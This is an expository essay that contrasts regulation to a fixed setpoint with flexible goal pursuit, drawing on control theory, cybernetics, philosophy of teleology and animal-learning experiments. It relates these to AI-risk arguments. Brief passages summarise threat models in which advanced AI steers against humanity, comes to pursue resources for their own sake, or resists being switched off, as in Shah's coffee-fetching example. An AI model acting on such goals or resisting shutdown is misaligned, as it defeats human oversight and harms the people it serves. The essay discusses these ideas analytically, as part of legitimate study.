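# Regulation to a fixed setpoint versus flexible pursuit of goals

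## Regulators, setpoints and the senses in which a target is fixed

A regulator is a device, such as a household thermostat, that keeps some quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the speed of an engine, at or near a chosen value despite outside influences. People say that a thermostat has a goal, a room at 20 degrees, and they say the same of a traveller who wants to reach Lisbon, compares flights, and takes a train when the airline goes on strike. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulators, describes the thermostat exactly. The accounts of the traveller, which come from philosophy and from research on artificial intelligence (AI), are less exact and less consistent with one another.

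Several warnings about advanced AI start from the claim that such systems will have goals, which could mean goals like a thermostat's or goals like a traveller's. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* sets out a common argument that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals and will work against us if those goals are even slightly misspecified. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain in the *Resources for Chapter 3* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by an AI that "wants" something they mean one that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings. Holden Karnofsky's *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the aims of future systems to a chess program's aim of checkmate.

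A thermostat steers reliably towards an outcome, as the traveller does, though the talk of plans and obstacles sounds more like the traveller. It is not obvious which of the traveller's further abilities the warnings depend on. One candidate is the layering of goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the thermostat as having a single goal and the person as having a stack of goals, each serving the one before: to be happy, to take a vacation, to pick a great destination and to book a flight. Booking the flight has its own routine of searching websites and paying. Separating this candidate from the others requires a closer look at the thermostat.

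### The feedback loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses a house with a gas furnace as an example. The plant is the thing under control, here the house, though the chapter also counts the furnace as part of it. A sensor in the thermostat measures the temperature. The setpoint, or reference, is the temperature the householder has chosen. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, and the difference between them is the error. When the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and lights the furnace. The furnace is the actuator, the part that can change the temperature. A disturbance is anything from outside that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as heat leaking through the walls and roof, wind, or an open door. The loop is closed because the furnace's heat changes the reading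 that switched the furnace on.

In the chapter's example, the air outside stays at 50°F and the thermostat is set to 55°F overnight. At six in the morning the setting rises to 65°F. The furnace runs until the room is slightly too warm, then shuts off. The room cools until it is slightly too cold, and the furnace lights again. The temperature cycles around 65°F for the rest of the day and never settles there.

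A loop of this kind needs very little information. The chapter's second example is a car's cruise control. A controller without feedback sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, and a hill with a one per cent grade slows the car from 65 miles per hour to 60. Once the controller also receives the speedometer reading, the same hill slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour, though the car then runs some 0.6 miles per hour slow even on level ground. The controller corrects an error in speed in the same way whatever the cause, and it contains no representation of the hill.

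A simple feedback loop, however, regulates its sensor's reading, which may differ from what people care about. A thermostat near a roaring fireplace, for example, leaves someone in the study cold. Simple feedback also acts only after an error has appeared. Pearson compares it to driving in thick fog, with only the road directly in front of the car in view. When designers can foresee a disturbance, they do better to use the forecast. In one power station, the boiler control receives the known daily cycle of electricity demand and raises the steam flow before the demand arrives.

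### Constant and moving references

Engineers distinguish a regulator, which holds an output steady against unknown disturbances, from a servo or tracking system, which follows a moving reference. An autopilot on a landing approach is a servo: it moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft on a descent path marked by a radio signal from the ground. Not everyone uses the terms this way. A textbook from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology uses "regulation" for both tracking and disturbance rejection, and "set-point tracking" for following a command that stays constant for a while and then jumps, as the thermostat's does at six in the morning. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a set of course notes from KTH in Stockholm, names the two problems separately but solves them in one framework. The distinction matters less for the question about goals than it seems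 to, because a servo's target is set from outside even if it changes every second.

Having a changeable target also does not distinguish agents from regulators, because a regulator's target can be changed too. A user can change a thermostat's setpoint with a dial. Cornelis Drebbel's egg incubator of about 1620, one of the earliest temperature regulators, had an adjustable setpoint that depended on the length of a rod that moved the furnace damper. An operator could also change the target speed of the governor that James Watt's workshop fitted to steam engines around 1788 by changing the length of a rod. Some recent thermostats set their own targets, using a motion detector to learn when anyone is home and working out a temperature schedule from that.

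Researchers have tried to draw the line by definition instead, but their definitions disagree about the thermostat. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says it does not meet the minimum requirements for an agent, because it only compares the current temperature with the setpoint and does not appraise what matters. *Agents and Devices* (2018), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats it as a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. The first, "if it is too cold, start heating", describes a device, and the second, "keep the temperature close to the command", describes an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The paper argues that an observer needs some further standard to decide which goals are meaningful, and that the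 choice of standard is arbitrary. Even if that choice is not arbitrary, saying that a system has a "goal" does little to settle whether it is an agent.

### Four questions inside "fixed" and "flexible"

The contrast between fixed and flexible goals combines four questions that are easier to answer separately: how much of the world the system models, how wide its range of means is (the actions and intermediate steps by which it reaches or holds a target), how wide a range of targets it could serve, and who or what sets the target. A system can be flexible in one of these respects and rigid in another. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* makes a similar comparison. It moves from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and notes at each step whether the thing contains a model, a search or an explicit target. Demski suspects that things become agent-like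 somewhere before the chess program, but declines to name one true dividing line.

A thermostat has only a reading and a setpoint, so it models almost nothing of the world. A homing missile needs a more detailed model because its target moves. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of missile guidance, describes a filter that uses noisy data from the missile's sensor to estimate the target aircraft's position, velocity and acceleration. This is an internal model, a part of the controller whose states track something outside it. Control theorists have proved that under certain conditions a perfect regulator must contain one. A chess program has a world model in a stronger sense because it can work out what would follow from moves that nobody has made, but it models only a board of 64 squares. The traveller's model includes timetables, weather and other people's reactions,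 and is wrong in many places.

As for means, the thermostat can switch the furnace on or off. The missile can turn by moving its fins, deflecting its thrust or firing side thrusters. Demski guesses that a missile computes its turns from explicit formulae without searching through alternatives. Palumbo's account of the classic guidance law, in which the missile turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating, supports this. A chess program does search, comparing very many sequences of moves before it picks one. This makes it a planner, but it considers only legal moves. A person's means have no such limit, which is sometimes a problem. The Pearson chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory whose job was to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under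 a cold tap. A thermostat could not have done this, because it can affect its sensor only through the heat.

A system can be easy to redirect and still have few possible targets. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would make it head for a different end state as dependably as before. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers would make it move the vase somewhere else, but a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not. The thermostat passes this test, but only for different temperatures, since no position of the dial will make it regulate humidity. The missile can pursue any object that its sensor can track, but only to close the distance.

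Whether a game-playing program can take up a new target depends on how it chooses its moves. Shah imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a huge table of answers. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, but the one using the table starts to lose. A chess program that searches could likewise be changed to lose as skilfully as it now wins, but it could not take up a target outside chess, whereas people can take up almost any target they can describe.

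The householder sets the thermostat's target, within limits that the manufacturer chose. A weapon control system determines before the missile is launched whether a target is worth engaging. In some designs the launching ship or aircraft keeps marking the target with a beam during the flight, while in others the missile needs no outside help once it has locked on. In both cases the missile pursues a target that somebody else selected. A chess program's programmers take its target from the rules of chess. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) distinguishes agents, which can generate their own goals, from control systems, whose goals come from a designer or from some process of selection, possibly an evolutionary one.

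But evolution shaped people too, and they seek many things they did not choose to seek. The traveller picks the flight for the sake of the vacation, so the flight is an instrumental goal, sought because it helps achieve a further target. It is harder to say where the highest target comes from. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models*, which describes its own idea as inchoate, suggests that people choose among goals and plans to maintain a picture of themselves, for example as successful or good. If so, the outermost process in a person is again a control loop, with an identity serving as the setpoint.

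*Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions came to affect the world differently. A thermostat would carry on as before after a change to the heater, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, the training process in machine learning is an agent, but the trained system generally is not once training has stopped. This is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the finished system will do, but it identifies the process that created a system as an easily overlooked source of its apparent purpose.

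These distinctions resolve some of the disagreement about examples. Karnofsky uses the chess program as his model of an aim, but *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes that the program has an aim that would carry over to the real world. The post attributes to Yudkowsky and many others the belief that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation, though a MIRI employee replied that they had never heard anyone express it. Both sides could agree that the program has many means of reaching its target on the board, that it has no model of anything beyond the board, and that others gave it the target. The remaining dispute is whether a system with a broader model and broader means would differ from the program in degree or in kind.

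### What training might add

If developers reward a system for finishing long tasks in which things go wrong, they reward recovery from errors, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this training to produce a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs within a set margin of the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment in full, and that it can pursue many goals, each given to it as an input. The theorem therefore concerns how much of the world the system models, and by itself gives no reason to think that training also installs a target of the system's own.

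Researchers dispute whether training does so. Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, holds that competence at long tasks and "wanting", in a purely behavioural sense, are more or less the same fact, because a chess program that wins however its opponent moves is already steering the board towards checkmate. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes how new targets might form. A system learns to gather information and resources because they help it to be useful. Working out that justification every time takes computation, so training gradually removes the step, and the system ends up pursuing resources for their own sake. Kokotajlo adds that an agent's goals may be stable only in a normal range of circumstances and unpredictable outside it. Shah accepts that misspecified goals would be dangerous in a system that had goals, but thinks an intelligent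 agent could in principle exist without accumulating power and resources.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as a process that strengthens patterns of thought according to the behaviour they are seen to cause. If that is right, reward alone would not distinguish between Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs as long as the rules stayed the same. The developers would learn which one they had only from a situation that training had left out, and the warnings are largely about such situations. Shah's example is a coffee-fetching machine that somebody tries to turn off.

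## The view that a goal is a state defended against disturbance

On one account, a system has a goal if it keeps bringing about some state of affairs despite disturbances, and the way to find out whether it does is to disturb it. How the system brings that state about is a separate question. On this account, it does not matter that someone who only watches Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs play under the ordinary rules cannot tell which one searches.

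*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic statement of this view. The seven-page paper, by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to wartime research on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

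### Purpose as the correction of error

The paper studies any object, living or not, only through its inputs and outputs. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as heading for a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, but not every machine is purposeful in this way. Designers build a roulette wheel so that it moves towards no particular outcome. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands move towards no final condition, and a gun works the same way whether or not the bullet hits anything.

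The torpedo steers by negative feedback, so its present error controls what it does next, as in the thermostat. The paper uses "teleological", an old philosophical term for explanation by ends, only for purposeful behaviour of this kind. Because the present error causes the torpedo's movement, explaining that movement by its end does not require a future state to cause it, which was the traditional worry about such explanations.

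People seem to work in a similar way. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the outcome without thinking about how far each muscle should contract. The comparison did more than rename what physiologists already knew, because it led to a medical hypothesis. A feedback machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot in one direction and then the other, swinging more and more widely until it misses its target. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same, and learned of a tremor that often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A patient with this tremor is steady at rest, but when he carries a glass to his mouth, his hand swings more and more until the water spills. The paper suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

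Some feedback systems also predict. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one of the target's path and one of the stone's, and the paper speculates that humans can combine more predictions than other mammals can. The definition of purpose is the same in all these cases, although the more complex ones involve a richer model of the world.

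The paper states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it counts a snake's strike as purposeful although the strike is too fast for any correction. Nahas reads this inconsistency as a loose use of the word "feedback": a signal from the prey starts the strike, but no signal guides it afterwards.

### Goals that are missing or out of reach

One objection to the view that signals from the goal must guide behaviour is that people pursue goals that do not exist. A person can go to the kitchen for an apple when there are none, and alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone. The usual source for this objection is Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), which contains many others. For example, Taylor objected that the definition of behaviour in the paper under discussion covers a perfectly still object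 if other things move around it. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They also widened the class of purposeful things to include a compass needle.

A better reply starts from the thermostat. If a house has no fuel, a room with its thermostat set to 20 degrees may never reach that temperature, but the thermostat still registers an error because the setpoint is stored in the thermostat itself. Feedback requires a reading and a standard to compare it with, and the goal need not exist anywhere for either to be available. A torpedo following a ship can be described as receiving signals from its goal, but that description fits a thermostat poorly.

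This reply relies on a standard inside the system, but the 1943 paper had undertaken to ignore the inside. According to Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Taylor, the philosopher Israel Scheffler and others were mainly attacking such "black box" assumptions. The idea of feedback may therefore survive the criticism better than the paper's behaviourism does.

Scheffler's own example, which Tugby (2024) retells in *The property of goal-directedness*, is harder to answer. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Nothing about the crouch shows that the cat is after a mouse rather than a bird. A defender of the account can reply that if a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it and keep chasing it around obstacles. But the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and nobody thinks it is crouching there for cream.

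A system can also have a goal when the conditional is false. The owner might produce some salmon just as the mouse emerges, and the cat would forget the mouse it had been waiting for. A person who really intends to unlock a door might give up at the sight of a forbidding lock. Restricting the conditional to cases where no obstacle interferes requires saying what an obstacle is. A full list would never end, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome makes the claim trivially true. Tugby does not think this settles the matter, but suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, one that explains how they would behave and does not reduce to a set of conditionals.

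Another proposed solution is that the cat's inner representation of a mouse fixes its goal, whether or not a mouse is present. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly contain representations. This objection is weaker for cats than for thermostats, and someone could accept that cats have representations while explaining thermostats without them.

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different difficulty about failure, which Nahas connects with the tremor. When the water spills, something has gone wrong for the patient, who wanted a drink, but when a machine swings out of control, something has gone wrong for the engineer. The feedback account describes both movements in the same terms and leaves out who set the target.

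### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat can cope with cold weather, but it cannot correct faulty wiring. If an electrician connects it so that the furnace lights when the room is too warm, it will keep heating the room. Animals can overcome problems of this sort. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) describes a student at a microscope who has to push the slide to the right to bring an object on the right into the centre. The student is clumsy at first but improves within a few days. An engine driver who crosses to the other side of the cab finds that bending the elbow, which used to close the throttle, now opens it. Whether an arm movement is correct depends on the situation, so the nervous system cannot simply store the correct movements. Ashby wanted to know what kind of machine could get its own parts into the right relation.

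The homeostat, a machine from 1948, demonstrated the idea of a goal as a state defended against disturbance. It depends on the notion of an essential variable, a quantity such as body temperature or blood sugar that must stay within limits for an animal to live. The machine has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The magnet's angle represents an essential variable, and the centre is the safe position. Each unit produces a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung, and this current runs through coils beside the other units' magnets and pushes them in turn, forming the first loop. With some settings of the connections, a nudge to one magnet makes all four move and then return to the centre, but with others the disturbance grows until the magnets reach the ends of their travel.

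A second loop acts only when a magnet passes a set limit. A relay then closes and moves that unit's rotary switch to its next position. Each position connects different resistors, with values taken from a table of random numbers, which change the strength and direction of the currents that reach the magnet. If the new connections are stable, the magnets come back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. Otherwise, a magnet soon crosses the limit again and the switch moves on. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ or 390,625 combinations.

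An experimenter could reverse one of the connections by hand, or tie two magnets together so they moved as one. The old settings then stopped working, and the switches stepped through new ones until the magnets settled near the centre again. Ashby calls the principle ultrastability and likens it to natural selection among patterns of behaviour, because unstable arrangements destroy themselves, leaving the stable ones.

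The homeostat's limits stay where the builder put them, and fixed limits of this kind lead some people to expect AI built on feedback to be safe. How the machine stays within those limits changes a great deal. Nobody could predict which of its 390,625 arrangements it would end up with after a given disturbance, and the builder need not have anticipated the disturbance. The machine has no model of what disturbs it, or at least none that anybody put there, although many readers take the good regulator theorem of 1970 to show that every good regulator needs one.

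Blind trial is slow, however. Suppose a larger machine has 20 units, each with an even chance of landing on a good setting at each trial. If all 20 must land on good settings in the same trial, the search takes 2²⁰ trials on average, or about a million. If each unit could keep a good setting while the others went on trying, it would take about six rounds. Ashby spent several chapters on this problem. His remedy was to use variables that stay constant for stretches, so that one part of the system can adapt without upsetting the rest.

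Others doubted that stability was the right thing to explain. Ashby had compared an organism's essential variables to the dials on a ship, which the crew must keep within a certain range. The crew does this, though, to get the ship somewhere. Nahas reports that the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon replied that stability is a means an organism uses to develop, and sometimes has to give up.

### Setpoints that other loops set

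A ship's destination could itself be a setpoint, one level up. This is roughly the theory of William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology. Powers (1993), in *Terminology of purposive behavior*, treats "goal", "want", "aim", "intention" and many similar words as indirect names for a single thing, which control theory calls the reference signal.

In this theory the nervous system is a stack of feedback loops, and the output of a higher loop is the setpoint of the loop below it. When someone drives to work, for example, one loop compares the car's position in the lane with the position the driver wants. If a gust of wind pushes the car to the left, that loop changes the target angle of the steering wheel instead of moving muscles directly. A lower loop then sets a new target position for the arms, and a loop below that sets new target tensions for the muscles. The muscles' targets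 change from moment to moment so that the car's target can stay the same. Slower loops higher in the stack have setpoints such as arriving by nine or keeping the job.

Each loop controls a perception. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin likewise describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs, and argues that psychologists are wrong to treat behaviour as a response to whatever came before it. An observer who did not know about the thermostat by the fireplace could make the same mistake and conclude that lighting a fire makes the study cold.

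The lower setpoints in the stack are instrumental goals, and a person drops them when they stop helping, as the traveller to Lisbon drops the flight when the airline goes on strike. The highest setpoints have no loop above them to set them. Powers proposed that they are innate and concern the basic condition of the body. If errors in them persist, the nervous system randomly changes its own connections until the errors shrink, much as the homeostat does. Most of a person's targets therefore change constantly, while a few stay nearly fixed.

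The top of the hierarchy may not be as fixed as that. An animal can have no interest in heroin until it is exposed to the drug, and then prefer it to food. Heroin may act on some variable that had an innate setpoint all along, but one could say the same of any new desire after it appears. Ngo's suggestion that people guide their behavior by a picture of themselves has the same structure as Powers's hierarchy, except that the top is not innate, since nobody is born with an identity as a successful lawyer.

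### Flint's optimizing systems

Each of these theories distinguishes a controller from the thing it controls. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* drops even that distinction. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system has to include everything involved. In one of the essay's examples, it consists of a team of builders, their materials and the site. If somebody removes a wall during the night, the builders replace it the next day, and the system still ends up containing the planned house.

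A much smaller example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x a short way downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which reaches zero where x² equals 2. The program can still reach 1.414 if someone overwrites x with a different number while it is running. Flint insists that every basin has an edge somewhere, but includes every number the computer can store in this one. That is slightly too broad, because the curve also reaches zero at −1.414, and a small negative number would send the program there.

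The definition leaves out some things that merely stay put. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. Billiard balls come to rest, but touching one changes where they all stop.

One of the three measures Flint uses to compare optimizing systems is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance, and how severe, a system can withstand and still move toward its target. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom after a push in any direction, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. But adding the robot also adds weaknesses, because a tiny change to its memory might disable it, or reverse a sign in its program so that it carries the ball to the highest point.

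Duality is how far one can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part being optimized. The two are easy to separate when a robot moves a vase, but impossible to separate in a tree. The tree grows towards its full size, regrows lost branches, and can send up a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base, but no part of it does this to the rest. Flint argues that its DNA is not the part that does the optimizing, because a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it, and that natural selection is not driving the growth of this particular tree.

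On the third measure, retargetability, the tree falls between the vase robot and the ball, because giving it a new target, such as a different leaf shape, would require making the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

A system can be robust without being easy to retarget. A tree recovers from injuries that would disable a robot, but it is much harder to redirect to a new goal. Disturbing a system and watching it recover therefore measures only its robustness.

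A review that accompanies *The ground of optimization* criticizes its definition for describing an attractor, a concept mathematicians already had, and for leaving out learning. Learning lets an agent steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Unless the definition requires this ability, the reviewer argues, anyone who worries about "optimization" in general will have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions than AI does.

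### Dennett's thermostat

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett gives a different argument for the continuity between thermostats and people. On this account, a thermostat's internal states are at most about something or other being too high or too low. Dennett suggests that one might credit the device with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but this credits it with too much, because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to a float and a valve to regulate the water in a tank.

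Dennett then gives the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is likely to be chilly. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. With every addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do without modification, and so fewer things its states could be about. In the end, the only interpretation workable in practice is that the device has beliefs about the warmth of this particular room. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real representation begins, and he places people further along it.

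Dennett's argument is persuasive about belief but less so about goals, because all the additions are to the device's model and its means. The target is still the householder's, a comfortable room. The scale also doesn't track how easily a system could take up a different target. The plain thermostat can be moved to a water tank because it contains nothing about rooms, while the elaborate one cannot. People are further along the scale than either, and they can adopt almost any target.

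### Testing from outside, and what passes

The great advantage of treating a goal as a defended state is that anyone can check whether a system has one. Tugby's book *Teleology* sets out the most exact version of this view, which comes from the American philosopher Ernest Nagel. A system is directed towards a state G if, whenever one part changes within some range K in a way that would by itself take the system out of G, the other parts change so that the system stays in G or returns to it. The wider the range K, the more goal-directed the system is. For example, when a person steps out into the cold, G is a body temperature of about 37°C, the loss of heat is the first change, and shivering is one of the changes that compensate for it.

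This does not require knowledge of the mechanism. Powers demonstrated it with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter puts a finger through one end and the subject, who has been told to keep the knot above a dot on the table, puts a finger through the other. As the experimenter's hand moves, the subject's hand makes mirror-image movements, and an onlooker who does not know the instructions may well think that the subject is copying. The onlooker would do better to look for something that stays still when it would be expected to move. Such a test can also reveal a goal that the designer did not intend. Tugby mentions Rosenblueth and Wiener's point that a weapon might turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, whatever its designer had in mind.

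The results are limited by which disturbances someone thought to try. More trials would not correct another kind of error. Tugby borrows an earlier critic's example of a bird of prey that always misjudges its attack and wounds its quarry without killing it, so that from the outside its goal appears to be wounding.

The other drawback is that this view counts very simple things as goal-directed. A ball at the bottom of a bowl returns there after a push, and a pendulum returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the states of the parts be independent of one another. A pendulum fails this requirement because the distance the wind has moved the weight determines the force that brings it back. *Teleology* asks whether the exclusion is worthwhile. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, one can say that the ball has a little of it and a homing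 missile has more. Flint also accepts the ball and the tree.

William James described the difference in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. Iron filings attracted to a magnet will press against a card held in front of it for as long as the card is there, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it. If a goal is a defended state, Romeo differs from the filings only in getting past more obstacles. Anyone who thinks he has something the filings lack altogether, such as an idea of Juliet, needs a different account of goals.

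## The view that a goal is a represented target that can be exchanged

The main rival of the feedback account holds that to have a goal is to represent an outcome, use that representation to work out what to do, and be such that a different representation would lead to different behavior. Romeo climbs the wall because he has Juliet in mind. If he still had Rosaline in mind, the girl he loved at the start of the play, he would climb a different wall. On this view, getting past obstacles is only a symptom of having a goal. The iron filings have no goal because nothing in them represents the magnet, and so they contain no representation that could be exchanged for another.

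### A taxi with a destination

Russell and Norvig (1995), in the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, introduce the contrast through the design of an automated taxi. The simplest program they consider is a set of condition–action rules, such as braking when the brake lights of the car in front come on. Rules that use only the current camera image are not enough for changing lanes, because cars in the next lane are out of sight whenever the driver is not looking in the mirror, so the taxi has to keep a running description of its surroundings. Updating it requires information about how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer a moment later) and what the taxi's actions do (five minutes of driving north on the freeway puts it about five miles further north). Later editions call this design a model-based reflex agent. It has a model of the world, but it is still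 a reflex agent because it acts on whichever rule matches the updated description.

At a junction, a taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on. The correct choice depends on where the passenger is going and can't be determined from any description of the junction alone. A goal-based agent stores the destination separately, predicts where each option would lead, and takes one that leads there.

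Let s be the taxi's description of its surroundings and f(s, a) the situation it predicts after taking action a. The goal-based taxi looks for an action, or a sequence of actions, that makes f(s, a) one of a set of desired situations, G. The reflex taxi applies a fixed rule, r(s). It may reach the same address just as reliably, because its designer could have worked out every turn in advance. But to send it somewhere else, the designer would have to replace all the rules about turning, whereas the goal-based taxi needs only a new G. Similarly, when it rains, the goal-based taxi only has to update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and its driving changes wherever braking matters, while somebody would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules.

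Two taxis can thus have equally good models of the world even if only one stores a destination. The extreme case of a system without a stored goal is a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations, as in Shah's tic-tac-toe example. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. They grant that it would do what its designer wanted. Apart from the table's size, their objection is that all the calculation was done beforehand, so the agent would be lost if the environment changed unexpectedly.

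A thermostat fits this scheme awkwardly. Its replaceable setpoint is easy to build but matters little by itself, and the thermostat never predicts how the furnace would affect the room. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024), a set of slides, maps the textbook's designs onto a thermostat by assigning condition–action rules, goals and utilities (numerical scores for how desirable a situation is) all to the setpoint. This omits what distinguishes the goal-based design, in which the target affects behaviour only through predictions.

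### Rats and spoiled food

Nobody can look up an animal's design the way a programmer can look up a taxi's, and for much of the twentieth century many psychologists took animals to be reflex agents. Thorndike's law of effect of 1911 held that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On that theory, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses because the lever is there, and it need not have any idea of the food. Others, such as Tolman, thought that the rat expected the food. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, recounts that the argument made little progress for decades because psychologists lacked a way to test the two theories against each other.

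In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind free, whatever they did. They then made one group dislike the food it had worked for and a control group dislike the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the method as injecting the rats after they ate with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced nothing. Those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

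The final test had to be run without food. If pressing had still delivered the spoiled food, a rat could have learned during the test that something nasty followed each press, and even a blind habit would have weakened. Without food, the rat has only its earlier learning to go on. The lever was the same as before, and the rats acquired their aversion after the lever training was over, so a bare connection between seeing the lever and pressing it should have been as strong as ever. To press less, a rat must combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever yields this food and that this food is now disgusting, which requires it to have stored something about which food the lever yields. The control group rules out the possibility that illness simply makes rats less active, because those rats had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was just as strong.

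Longer training can abolish the effect. In an experiment by Adams that Nelson describes, rats earned a reward for each lever press until they had earned either 100 or 500. Half of each group then learned to dislike the food. When tested without food, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others if they had earned 100 rewards, but just as much if they had earned 500. When the lever delivered food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less regardless of how long they had trained. The rats with longer training had therefore learned that the food was bad, but this didn't affect their pressing until the food arrived. Their pressing had changed from an action aimed at an outcome into a habit, with no outward sign of the change.

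Repetition alone does not explain the change. Adams also trained rats that pressed about 500 times but earned only 100 rewards. They stopped pressing for spoiled food if their training had been packed into two days, but not if it had been spread over ten. Other rats earned few rewards but received as many free ones as the long-trained rats had earned, and they also became insensitive to the spoiling. Dickinson suggested that the change depends on whether the animal still experiences a link between how much it presses and how much it gets. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what would happen if it pressed more or less. This would also explain why habits form sooner when a reward becomes available only after a certain time has passed, since extra presses then earn little extra food.

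The evidence for the effect of long training is mixed, though. Colwill and Rescorla gave rats moderate practice at one response and extensive practice at another, and found both responses equally sensitive to the food being spoiled. Nelson thinks that using several responses and rewards may have kept the link between pressing and food noticeable. According to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, other researchers have also sometimes failed to reproduce the effect in animals.

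Even when a habit does form, the animal may still represent the outcome. When Coutureau and Killcross inactivated a small region of the prefrontal cortex in rats with long training, the rats' behaviour became sensitive to the value of the food again. Nelson infers that training had suppressed the rats' knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. The same animal can therefore contain both of the textbook's designs, and which one controls its lever pressing can change.

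It is harder to give a rat a new target than to give a taxi a new destination. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to get sugar water by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or, for half the rats, the reverse. They injected one group with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, immediately after the session, and another group six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less than the other group did, but the earlier action just as much. In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill. It seems that a rat has to taste the sugar again after its illness to learn that it no longer wants it. The experiments removed a target without replacing it, so they are better evidence that rats represent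 outcomes than that one outcome can be swapped for another.

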